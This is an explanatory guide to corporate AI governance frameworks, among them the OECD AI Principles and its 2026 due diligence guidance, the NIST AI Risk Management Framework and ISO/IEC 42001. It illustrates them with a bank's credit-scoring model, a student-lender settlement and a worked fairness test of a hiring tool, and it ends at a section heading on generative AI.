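# Reference frameworks for corporate AI governance: the OECD AI Principles, NIST guidance, the EU ethics guidelines, ISO/IEC 42001, and Google's AI Principles and model cards

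## What a governance framework is and what kinds there are

AI governance is the set of roles, rules, checks and records by which an organisation decides how it builds, buys and uses artificial intelligence. A governance framework is a published document that an organisation uses to structure this work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, set out its AI Principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in 2023. The European Union issued ethics guidelines in 2019 and adopted a law, the AI Act, in 2024. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. Google published its own AI Principles in 2018 and introduced the model card, a short document that accompanies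 a model, in 2019.

### Why companies write rules, and why they borrow them

A bank might buy a credit-scoring model from a software vendor and use its scores to approve, refuse or price loans. Before the first application arrives, someone has to decide who may overrule a score, whether the model is accurate enough for the bank's customers, what reason refused applicants will receive, and what would make the bank stop using the model. Without written rules, loan officers will settle these questions case by case and reach different answers.

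The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators jointly issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026, and it covers models that banks buy from vendors. A vendor may keep its code, data and methods to itself, but the regulators say the bank should still validate the model, using its own staff or outsiders. The bank should understand how the vendor designed the model and what data went into it, and later compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did. The regulators also want "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get something changed. A good part of the guidance covers clear policies and defined responsibilities, because somebody has to appoint those people, list the models in use and keep the records.

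A Massachusetts case illustrates what can happen when a company lacks governance rules or doesn't follow them. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used its own AI models, agreed to pay $2.5 million to end an investigation, as the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reported in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations. According to the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, underwriters could override the models on both approval and price until 2018, although a written policy reserved such exceptions for a senior credit officer or committee. No policy explained how to make an exception, and nobody routinely recorded them. The document also says that underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to weigh them. Another policy required written confirmation that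 each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair-lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any.

The same settlement suggests one reason why companies usually start from a published document. Earnest must now write a governance programme that reflects, at a minimum, "applicable guidance and best practices" for AI governance and risk management. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office named no particular document, but a company in that position is probably better off pointing to a recognised framework than defending its own rules. The settlement also lists changes in industry norms among the events that may call for new tests of the lender's models.

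Adopting a published framework also saves time, because much of the drafting is already done. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a template that organisations can adopt. A published framework also gives buyer and seller a shared vocabulary. If the bank asks its vendor for a model card, both sides have some idea of what the vendor should provide.

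### Five kinds of document

A statement of principles sets out values and aims in general terms. For example, a bank applying the principle that its decisions should be fair would have to work out for itself what makes a credit score fair. The OECD AI Principles, the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and Google's AI Principles are all statements of principles, though Google wrote its principles for itself.

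Risk-management guidance describes how to find out what could go wrong, judge how serious it would be, choose controls and monitor whether they work. A control is a specific measure, with an owner and evidence, that reduces a risk or meets a requirement. At the bank, an example would be a monthly comparison of predicted and actual defaults, signed by a named analyst. NIST's framework provides such guidance for organisations in any sector, and the OECD added its own due diligence guidance for companies in 2026. The bank regulators' document provides similar guidance for a single industry.

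A management-system standard is stricter in form because it sets requirements that an outside auditor can check one by one. These requirements apply to an organisation's management system, which is the policies, roles, processes and reviews it uses to set and pursue objectives. According to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/IEC 42001 is the first international management-system standard for AI.

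Laws such as the EU AI Act impose duties on companies whether or not they have agreed to them. Older laws also apply to AI. Massachusetts pursued Earnest under consumer protection and fair-lending statutes, without needing a statute on AI.

The narrowest kind of framework is a documentation format, a fixed set of headings under which developers record facts about a model. A group of researchers, mostly at Google, proposed one such format, the model card. A bank can learn a good deal about a product on offer from its model card, but the format doesn't specify who at the bank should read it.

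People sometimes refer to the "EU AI Act ethics guidelines", which conflates two separate texts. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019, and these are not legally binding. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 as a regulation, which companies within its scope must obey. A company that says it follows "the EU guidelines" has therefore not said whether it complies with the Act.

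### Binding force, subject and checking

A document's tone is a poor guide to its legal status. The OECD AI Principles read like a treaty, but they are part of a Recommendation, which the OECD classes as not legally binding. The Recommendation is a political commitment, and the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to carry it out. OECD Decisions, by contrast, bind all member countries except those that abstain. The Recommendation also calls on companies to apply the principles but does not legally require them to. NIST likewise describes its framework as voluntary, and no general rule requires companies to adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

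Whether a company can safely ignore a voluntary framework depends on its contracts, its supervisors and any settlements it has signed. ISO notes that certification is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries. Earnest's settlement made "best practices" an obligation for that company. The Federal Reserve guidance contains no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices.

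Frameworks also differ in what they cover. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its AI work, whereas a model card covers one model. The AI Act attaches its main duties to particular systems, according to their use. An "AI management system" is a set of human arrangements and should not be confused with an "AI system", which is a piece of technology. A vendor's certificate for its management system shows that the vendor met the requirements for an orderly process, but it does not show whether the score works for the bank's own applicants. According to the Federal Reserve guidance, similar models can carry different risks at two banks. Even a sound and accurate model becomes risky when a bank misapplies it.

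Earnest allegedly failed at both levels. Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Testing the model could have revealed this problem, but it would not have revealed the unrecorded exceptions, which were a fault in the organisation.

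Frameworks also differ in who checks compliance. A company that adopts a set of principles or the NIST framework ordinarily judges its own performance, while certification requires an independent body. Whether rules are binding does not determine who does the checking. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but its certificates come from outside auditors. The settlement binds Earnest, but Earnest runs the required annual fair-lending tests itself, though it must report regularly on its compliance to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. Self-assessment is not necessarily lax. For the bank regulators, the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on the reviewers' place in the organisation chart. Customers cannot easily see that rigour from outside, and a certificate is one way to make up for this.

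### Certification and accreditation

ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition by another independent body that the certifier works according to international standards. The bank's software vendor would seek certification, and the firm that audits the vendor would seek accreditation. According to the Swiss Accreditation Service's *Accreditation and certification*, the accreditor assesses technical competence and needs an expert in each field to do so, while the certifier mainly attests that an activity complies with a standard. Certification can apply to products, processes, systems or persons, so a buyer should first check what a certificate covers.

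ISO is not part of this chain. It writes standards, including standards for how certifiers should work, but it issues no certificates and does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. A company that advertises itself as "certified by ISO" is therefore making a false claim. If the company instead names the standard and the certification body, a customer can check the claim with that body or, for accredited certificates, in the international database IAF CertSearch. Accreditation is optional, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable, but the customer has no independent confirmation that such a certifier is competent.

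### What counts as an AI system

Any set of rules for AI has to define what it applies to, and several frameworks use the OECD's definition. Under this definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that works towards "explicit or implicit" objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence physical or virtual environments. Systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

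According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, the drafters defined "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is a more tangible subject for policy. The verb "infers" covers both the building phase, when developers derive the model from data, and the use of the finished model, such as turning an application into a score. An objective is explicit when a developer encodes it directly. It is implicit when, for instance, developers give a driving system a rule to stop at red lights but don't encode the purpose of avoiding accidents. Training data can also contain objectives that the engineers are unaware of. The clause on adaptation matters to anyone who tests AI, because a test result may no longer hold if the system goes on learning afterward.

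The definition is broad, and its limits are not precise. The OECD explains that it covers simple systems as well as complex ones, and models that people build by hand as well as those derived from data. It probably covers a scorecard whose variables and weights a lender's staff chose themselves, which is how Earnest's refinancing model began. Other documents set different limits, so a bank can own a system that one document covers and another excludes. The Federal Reserve guidance excludes simple arithmetic and many rule-based processes. It also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), one of the three regulators behind the guidance, has given its bank examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic AI.

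A borrowed definition can also become outdated when its source is revised. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 text and a 2022 ISO/IEC standard. In November 2023 the OECD added "content" to its list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. NIST's earlier list omits the word but begins with "such as", so it does not exclude content. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the revised definition would probably be used in the EU's AI Act, and the adopted Act follows it closely.

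Alongside the definition, the OECD describes a lifecycle of seven phases. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, notes that NIST partly adapted this too. The table applies the phases to the bank and shows a division of labour, which would vary by contract.

| Phase in the OECD lifecycle | When a bank buys a credit-scoring model |
|---|---|
| Plan and design | The vendor decides what the score should predict |
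| Collect and process data | The vendor assembles records of past loans |
| Build models or adapt existing ones | The vendor builds the model and may customise it for the bank |
| Test, evaluate, verify and validate | The vendor tests its product; the bank validates it for its own applicants |
| Make available for use or deploy | The bank connects the score to its loan decisions |
| Operate and monitor | The bank compares predicted defaults with actual ones |
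| Retire or decommission | The bank withdraws the model from use |

The phases often repeat and need not follow this order. An organisation may decide to retire a system at any point during operation and monitoring. The OECD calls everyone who plays an active part in the lifecycle an "AI actor". This includes organisations that only deploy or operate a system, so the bank is an AI actor even though it did not build the system. The applicant whose loan it refuses belongs only to the wider group of "stakeholders", which includes everyone an AI system affects, directly or indirectly.

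## The OECD AI Principles and the 2026 due diligence guidance

The OECD AI Principles were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Of the ten main provisions in the Recommendation that contains them, five concern public policy and the other five also apply to companies, though only in general terms. In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which describes practical steps a company can take to apply them.

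### Legal status and adherents

The Recommendation is a political commitment rather than a law. Governments that accept it, which the OECD calls Adherents, need not be OECD members. They agree to promote and implement the five principles and to follow the five policy recommendations at home. The text sets no penalty for failing to do so, but an OECD committee must report on how the Recommendation is working by 2029 and at least every ten years after that. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* argues that the non-binding form lets countries with different cultures and economies adapt the principles at a manageable pace.

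The OECD AI Principles probably have at least 48 Adherents, although the OECD's overview page gives the number as 47. The OECD (2024) already counted 47, including the European Union, when it revised the principles in May 2024, and Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reported another accession in June 2025.

Companies cannot become Adherents. The Recommendation only calls on them, as AI actors, to implement the principles according to their roles. A company that announces it follows the OECD AI Principles is making its own promise, and the Recommendation has no procedure for checking whether the company keeps it.

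### What the five principles ask of a company

Principle 1.1 concerns inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Companies should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities, including underrepresented groups and protecting the environment. A bank about to buy a credit-scoring model could ask whether the model will widen or narrow access to loans. The bank would have to decide for itself how much benefit is enough, which makes this principle the hardest of the five to turn into a control.

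Under principle 1.2, companies should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including non-discrimination, privacy, fairness and labour rights, throughout a system's lifecycle. They should also put safeguards in place, such as the capacity for human oversight, including safeguards that address misuse and uses outside the intended purpose. For example, an employer might screen job applicants with a score designed for lending, a use the vendor could forbid in the contract.

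Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, covers four kinds of information. People should be able to learn, in general terms, what an AI system can and cannot do. They should know when they are dealing with one, including at work. Where it is "feasible and useful", they should receive a plain account of the data, factors or logic behind an output. Anyone adversely affected by an output should receive enough information to challenge it. The "feasible and useful" condition applies only to the third kind, so a bank whose model is too complex to explain in full should still give a refused applicant enough information to contest the refusal.

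The OECD acknowledges in its 2026 guidance that reducing a model to variables people can understand may make it less accurate, and that the extra expense of providing explanations weighs most on small firms. Companies can choose the form of explanation that suits the case, such as giving the main factors in a decision or explaining why two seemingly similar applicants got different results. They need not publish their code or datasets unless a law requires it.

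Under Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, a system should function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable" risk, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. A company therefore has to test for more than normal use. A bank that has tried a model only on honest and complete applications does not yet know what will happen once applicants learn which answers raise their scores.

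Under the same principle, people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system safely if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Applications will keep arriving after the bank switches off a scoring model, so it needs another way to decide them and staff who know how to use it. The OECD suggests writing a response plan before deployment that sets out which events call for a correction, who belongs to the response team and which decisions happen automatically. It recommends extensive testing and "a high bar" before a suspended system returns to use. Principle 1.4 also includes a clause on information integrity, which matters more to a company whose system generates text or images than to a lender.

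Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles. It calls in particular for traceability and systematic risk management.

Traceability means keeping records of the datasets, processes and decisions in a system's lifecycle, so that someone can later analyse an output or answer an inquiry. Underwriters at the student lender Earnest Operations allegedly made exceptions to its models without routinely recording them. If so, the company would have struggled to explain why one applicant got an exception and another did not. The OECD's 2026 guidance lists what a company could document: the sources of the data and how it was processed, the complete code and the software libraries it needs, the settings needed to reproduce the outputs, the thresholds for monitoring, and the model's known limitations and biases. A bank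 that buys its model will not hold all of this, so it should agree with the vendor on who keeps which records.

Companies should manage risks systematically in every phase of the lifecycle "on an ongoing basis", so a single review before launch is not enough. The OECD mentions harmful bias and risks to human rights, safety, security, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property. Companies should also work with suppliers, users and others to address these risks. For the bank, that would include telling the vendor when the model performs badly on the bank's applicants.

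Most of these provisions include a qualification such as "appropriate to the context" or "consistent with the state of the art". The principles contain no thresholds, tests or deadlines. Two banks could treat refused applicants very differently and both say they follow principle 1.3. A company can use the principles to identify the questions its rules must answer, but it will have to find the answers elsewhere.

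### The recommendations to governments and the two revisions

Under the policy recommendations, governments should invest in research on trustworthy AI, support shared data and computing infrastructure, adopt policies that let companies test systems under controlled conditions, prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and cooperate internationally, for example on technical standards. The recommendations affect companies mostly through national policy. By May 2023, governments in over 70 jurisdictions had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives that follow the principles, according to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*.

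The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system. The May 2024 changes matter more to a company that copied the 2019 wording into its own policy. The OECD added language on uses outside the intended purpose, intentional and unintentional misuse, misinformation and information integrity, and safe override, repair and decommissioning. It also clarified what information companies should disclose and made responsible business conduct and environmental sustainability explicit parts of the text. It expanded the provisions on traceability and risk management and moved them to the accountability principle. A policy based on the 2019 text may therefore not cover how to shut a system down safely, so it helps if a company records which version it used.

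### From principles to due diligence

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026. The guidance takes a method from the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct and applies it to AI. Those guidelines are voluntary standards that date from 1976 and cover human rights, labour, the environment, bribery, consumer interests and other subjects. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the guidance is the only government-backed framework that covers the whole AI value chain, from the suppliers of data to the users of finished systems. The OECD says that all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU support the guidance.

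The OECD uses "due diligence" to mean the continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and remedying harm linked to a business. It defines risk as the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society. If a bank uses an AI model to assess loan applications, its ordinary risk register might list losses from unpaid loans, whereas due diligence would start with the applicants the model wrongly refuses. Due diligence also covers harm that a company's suppliers and customers cause.

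The process has six steps. A company puts responsible conduct into its policies and management systems, identifies and assesses harms, stops or reduces them, tracks the results, communicates what it has done, and provides or supports a remedy where appropriate. The company carries out these steps at the same time and repeats them.

The OECD sorts companies into three groups by activity:

- **Group 1** supplies inputs such as data, labelling, code, capital, cloud services and hardware.
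- **Group 2** designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates AI systems.
- **Group 3** uses AI systems in its operations, products or services.

A company can belong to several groups. The bank that buys a scoring model is in Group 3, and its vendor is in Group 2. If the bank adapts the model, it may also be in Group 2. Companies that only use AI should weigh its risks against the other risks in their business, and may find that a risk unrelated to AI deserves attention first. The OECD uses "deploy" to mean making a system available for use, whereas a "deployer" under the EU AI Act is closer to a Group 3 user.

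The OECD expects small firms to carry out due diligence too, but in proportion to their size, their involvement in a harm and its severity. It recognises that a start-up may have little money to consult the people affected and little influence over its suppliers. It encourages small firms to share costs and information through industry initiatives, within the limits of competition law, and encourages larger companies to help the small firms they do business with.

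The guidance is voluntary. The OECD says a company's first obligation is to obey domestic law, and it warns companies not to rely on the guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance.

### Causing, contributing to and being linked to harm

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. The OECD distinguishes three degrees of involvement.

| Involvement | When it applies | What the company should do |
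|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has occurred |
| Contributing | The company's activities produce the harm in combination with those of others, or lead, help or encourage another party to cause it | Stop or prevent its contribution, remedy its part in the harm, and use its influence to reduce the remaining risk |
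| Direct link | Another business causes the harm, and a business relationship connects it to the company's operations, products or services | Use its influence to get the other business to prevent or reduce the harm |

A company counts as contributing to a harm only if its contribution is substantial. In one of the OECD's scenarios, Company X sells software that monitors workers and flags behaviour such as frequent negative statements about their employer. The buyer, which has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting, uses the results to help decide whom to dismiss for organising a union. Company X contributed to this harm because the intended use of its product was likely to cause harm, the design lacked sufficient safeguards and the customer's record was a warning. In a variation, a university obtains the same software for a study of productivity and then secretly monitors its own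 staff. The OECD concludes that Company X did not substantially facilitate this harm, since neither the stated use nor the customer gave reason to expect it. A vendor therefore needs to find out how a buyer plans to use its product and how that buyer has behaved in the past.

### One harm through the six steps

Data labellers tag images, text or recordings so that developers can train models on them. They can face low wages, long hours and distress from harmful content, as the OECD noted when it launched the guidance. In another of the guidance's scenarios, Company Y is developing an AI system to detect a form of skin cancer and buys its training images from Company B. Company B's workers label thousands of images, some graphic, and many report that the work has damaged their mental health. Company B offers no psychological support and has no system for engaging with its workers, and local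 law gives them little protection.

Company Y is directly linked to this harm through its purchase. The OECD uses the scenario only to illustrate this link, but practical examples elsewhere in its guidance suggest what Company Y could do at each step.

**Step 1, policies and management.** Company Y commits to the OECD standards and makes a senior manager responsible for due diligence. It involves its purchasing staff because they choose the data suppliers. It states its expectations in supplier contracts and checks new suppliers before buying from them. Company Y should also examine its own buying practices, because a very low price or a short deadline, for example, could make it harder for Company B to treat its workers well.

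In **step 2, identification and assessment**, Company Y lists where its data comes from and looks for warning signs, such as graphic material or a country with weak labour protection. It asks Company B about working conditions but also consults the workers, trade unions or independent experts, because a supplier has reasons to present itself well. It then works out how it is involved in the harm and compares this harm with others it has found. Priority depends on likelihood and severity, which covers how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. Lasting psychological injury to many workers, for example, would rank high.

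In **step 3, prevention and mitigation**, the two companies agree on a corrective plan with deadlines and ways to measure progress. The plan might require Company B to offer psychological support and set up a channel for complaints, and the workers should have a say in it. Company Y can promise future orders in return for improvement or, as far as competition law allows, join other customers in asking for it. It can also suspend the relationship or, as a last resort, end it. Ending the relationship would remove Company Y's link to the harm, but the workers might lose their jobs, and the OECD asks companies to consider such effects before leaving.

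In **step 4, tracking**, Company Y checks whether conditions have improved. Regular assessments, including conversations with the workers, would show this better than Company B's signature on a new policy, which would be weak evidence.

**Step 5 is communication.** Company Y reports the risk it found, why it prioritized that risk, what it did and the results. It may protect commercially confidential information. It should present the report in a form the workers can use, not only in an annual report for investors.

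In **Step 6 (remedy)**, Company B should provide the remedy because it caused the harm. This could include compensation and psychological care. Company Y should press Company B to provide it. If Company Y keeps buying from Company B and does nothing to reduce the risk, it may over time go from being directly linked to the harm to contributing to it, and it would then share responsibility for the remedy.

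If none of this happens, the workers or their union can complain to a National Contact Point, a state-linked body that promotes the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises and handles disputes about them. Any individual or organisation can bring a case in the country where a company operates or is based, even if the conduct took place elsewhere, so the labellers could complain about Company Y in its home country. The contact point offers mediation or a similar procedure. It must issue a final statement when the case ends, and it can also make recommendations. The procedure depends on consent, so it is much weaker than a court, but it allows formal complaints against companies under voluntary standards. The OECD suggests that contact points may find the AI guidance useful when they decide such cases.

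### Criticism of the "risk-agnostic" approach

The OECD calls the guidance "risk-agnostic", meaning that its method does not depend on a fixed list of harms. The OECD says it chose this approach so that the guidance would "remain evergreen" as research and policy views on AI risks change. Each company should identify its own priorities, and can draw on the lists of risks in other frameworks.

Civil society groups and trade unions objected to this choice. OECD Watch, which represents civil society at the responsible OECD committee, regrets in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the text does not list and illustrate the wide range of harms to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also faults the OECD for not pointing out that repressive governments might misuse AI, and for only implying that other standards are weak on remedy and on involving the people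 affected. OECD Watch still finds the guidance useful because the six steps cover matters that many other laws and standards miss.

The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) was harsher. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, it calls the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information". TUAC argues that concrete recommendations on specific risks would have let unions compare a company's practice with the OECD's standards and work with the company to close the gaps. It also criticizes the guidance for not recognizing collective bargaining.

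Some of this criticism goes too far. TUAC says the guidance does not mention AI's risks in the workplace or acknowledge its use against freedom of association, but the Company X scenario describes that. The OECD also warns companies against letting their systems help repress peaceful protest, and its list of high-risk uses, taken from other frameworks, includes recruitment and credit scoring.

The main objection still stands, because a list of uses does not tell a company which harms to look for, and the few scenarios cover only a handful of harms. Wanting the text to last is reasonable, but it is a poor reason to leave out well-documented harms, and the OECD could update a list as it has updated the Recommendation. The omission matters most in Step 2, where a small company without the experts a large one can hire may overlook a problem that a simple list would have included.

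An online tool could fill part of this gap. When the OECD launched the guidance, it promised a navigation tool "later this year" with updates on new frameworks and use cases. Australia's National Contact Point, in its *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), expected a tool in mid-2026 that would help companies understand AI risks and compare national frameworks with the guidance. The OECD published a due diligence policy mapping tool in July 2026, but it compares policies on due diligence in general and appears to be a separate project. The tools menu shown with the OECD's December 2026 article *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* includes a monitor of AI incidents and a toolkit for mapping AI policy, but no navigator for the guidance, so the promised tool had probably not launched by then. Until it does, companies looking for examples of specific harms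 can start with the incident monitor, which collects cases from press reports around the world.

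## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its companion documents

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers many of the same topics as the OECD's due diligence guidance but divides the work into smaller pieces. It lists 72 outcomes an organisation can aim for, such as having an inventory of its AI systems. NIST supplements the framework with an online Playbook of suggested actions and a 2024 document on generative AI. NIST is revising the framework, partly on orders from the White House.

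### Who wrote it and why it is voluntary

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements, tools and standards. It does not regulate companies and cannot fine them for ignoring its advice. Congress directed it to write the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as a resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the work took 18 months, and more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

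The framework is meant for organisations of any size or sector, which may apply all or part of it. It is voluntary, but some US state laws refer to it, which can give a company a legal reason to follow it.

### How NIST defines risk

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but it prescribes no formula for combining them. Many organisations multiply the two, which is simple but can hide important differences. For example, a 10% chance of wrongly refusing 50 loan applicants and a 1% chance of wrongly refusing 500 both give five expected wrongful refusals, yet a bank might reasonably worry more about the second.

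The consequences can be good or bad, and can affect individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. Unlike the OECD's due diligence guidance, NIST's definition therefore covers a bank's own losses from unpaid loans as well as harm to applicants.

NIST acknowledges that AI risks are hard to measure. Experts do not agree on reliable metrics, and laboratory results may not hold in everyday use. A vendor may measure risk differently from its customer, or not disclose how it measures it. A company that replaces human decisions with a model also needs to know how well the humans did, which it may never have measured. For example, if a bank has no figures on how often its loan officers misjudged applicants, it cannot tell whether a scoring model is an improvement.

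An organisation's risk tolerance is its readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. NIST does not generally say how much risk is acceptable. Organisations should use the limits that laws or industry rules already set and, where there are none, define a reasonable tolerance themselves. But if severe harm is occurring, serious negative effects are imminent or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

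### Seven characteristics of a trustworthy system

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

- Valid and reliable: the system meets the requirements of its intended use and continues to do so over time.
- Safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it resists unauthorised access and can withstand or recover from attacks and unexpected changes.
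- Accountable and transparent: people who interact with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and it is clear who made which decisions.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means for the task at hand.
- Privacy-enhanced: its design protects values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal data.
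- Fair, with harmful bias managed: its developers and users have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination.

Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since explaining a credit score is of little use if the score does not predict defaults. Accountability and transparency affect all the other characteristics, because outsiders can hardly judge whether an opaque system is safe or fair.

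The characteristics can conflict. Accuracy can be in tension with explanation, as the OECD also acknowledges. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data is sparse, which can affect fairness. For example, if a bank has only a few hundred applicants from a minority group and blurs their records to protect them, its model might serve them worse. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot settle it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. The organisation should resolve the conflict openly and be able to justify the result.

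### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The practical part of the framework consists of four functions, which NIST breaks down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a culture for managing AI risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Establishes what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it may affect | 5 | 18 |
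| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides how to respond to the risks and carries out the response | 4 | 13 |

The Govern function applies to the whole organisation. Among other things, it calls for the organisation to keep an inventory of its AI systems, train its staff, plan how to retire systems safely and prepare for failures in high-risk systems that it buys from others. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. One subcategory calls for defined roles in overseeing AI systems. A lender applying it would have to decide who may override a credit model and make sure staff follow that rule, as the Earnest case illustrates.

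The other three functions apply to particular systems. Under Map, a bank considering a scoring model would write down its purpose, the laws that apply, the model's knowledge limits and the consequences of its errors. It would also estimate the likelihood and size of each effect on applicants, using sources such as incident reports and experience with similar systems. The bank should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. NIST includes this decision because some problems do not need AI.

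Measure is the longest function, with 22 subcategories. Thirteen of them are in a single category, which covers tests of the trustworthy characteristics. The organisation chooses metrics for the most significant risks first and records which risks it will not or cannot measure. That record is useful because a report containing only successful tests can suggest that nothing was left out. The organisation also tracks risks after launch and gives the people affected a way to report problems and appeal against results.

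Under Manage, the organisation decides whether the system should proceed, ranks the risks and chooses a response to each. It can reduce a risk, transfer it (through insurance, for example), avoid it by not using the system for that purpose, or accept it. It documents the risk that remains, makes sure someone can switch the system off, and tells affected people about incidents and errors.

NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern, continue with Map and then move to Measure or Manage, returning to earlier functions as circumstances change. It warns against treating the subcategories as a checklist. Most subcategories describe a result, such as having a policy in place, without specifying how to achieve it. The Playbook provides some guidance on method, with suggested actions, questions to document and further reading for each subcategory.

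### From a subcategory to a test

Measure 2.11, under which fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented", shows how much an organisation has to add. It also refers back to the Map function, so the organisation should already have identified whom the system might treat unfairly.

NIST's *Measure*, the relevant part of the Playbook, expands this line into two dozen suggested actions. An organisation should identify the types of harm and the groups at risk, measure the harm with a general fairness metric or one developed for the case, and look for differences between and within groups. It should define an acceptable level of difference and decide what to do if the system exceeds it. NIST also asks organisations to consider three sources of bias, none of which requires intent to discriminate: systemic bias in institutions and society, statistical bias from unrepresentative data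 or faulty methods, and human bias in how people build a system or read its output.

Suppose an employer wants to use an AI tool to select job applicants for interview. While mapping the risks, it notes that the tool might pass over qualified women, because the vendor trained it on past hiring decisions. NIST names several metrics without recommending one for this case. The employer chooses two:

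1. Demographic parity compares the share of women and the share of men whom the tool selects.
2. Equal opportunity compares the same shares among qualified applicants only.

The employer still needs a limit for each metric. For the first, it can borrow the "four-fifths" rule from US federal guidelines on employee selection, which NIST cites in its 2022 report on bias in AI. Under this rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The employer finds no such rule for the second metric, so its managers settle on a gap of at most five percentage points. They write down both limits before the test so that they aren't tempted to adjust them after seeing the results.

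The employer then tries the tool on 600 men and 400 women without letting it affect any decision. The tool selects 180 men (30%) and 84 women (21%). The women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the four-fifths limit. Recruiters who have not seen the tool's selections judge 200 of the men and 130 of the women qualified. The tool selects 150 of these men (75%) but only 78 of these women (60%), a gap of 15 percentage points.

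| Field | Entry in the employer's record |
|---|---|
| System and use | Vendor's screening tool, selection for interview |
| Harm identified under Map | Tool passes over qualified women |
| Tests | Selection rates of women and men; the same rates among applicants whom recruiters judged qualified |
| Limits, set in advance | Ratio of at least 0.80; gap of at most 5 points |
| Results | Ratio of 0.70; gap of 15 points |
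| Decision | Do not use the tool; ask the vendor to find the cause; repeat both tests |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |
| Next test | Before any launch, then every three months |

This is now a complete control, with an owner, a limit and evidence. It also informs Manage 1.1, the decision on whether the system should go ahead. For that decision, NIST advises organisations to use their test results and weigh the risks against the benefits.

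The four-fifths ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If the tool had selected 9 of 30 men and 4 of 20 women, it would fail with a ratio of 0.67, although a gap like that could easily arise by chance. If it had selected 1,800 of 6,000 men and 1,080 of 4,000 women, it would pass with a ratio of 0.90, although chance would be very unlikely to produce that gap among so many applicants. NIST notes in the bias report that US federal appeals courts disagree on whether someone who sues over such a gap must show that it is large in practice as well as statistically significant. The employer would do well to record both the size of the gap and its statistical significance.

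Repairing the tool can also create legal problems. The most obvious fix, a lower passing score for women, would rely on demographic data, and NIST warns in the Playbook that such techniques may conflict with laws against intentional discrimination. The employer should therefore consult a lawyer before asking the vendor for a fix.

### Profiles and the twelve risks of generative AI

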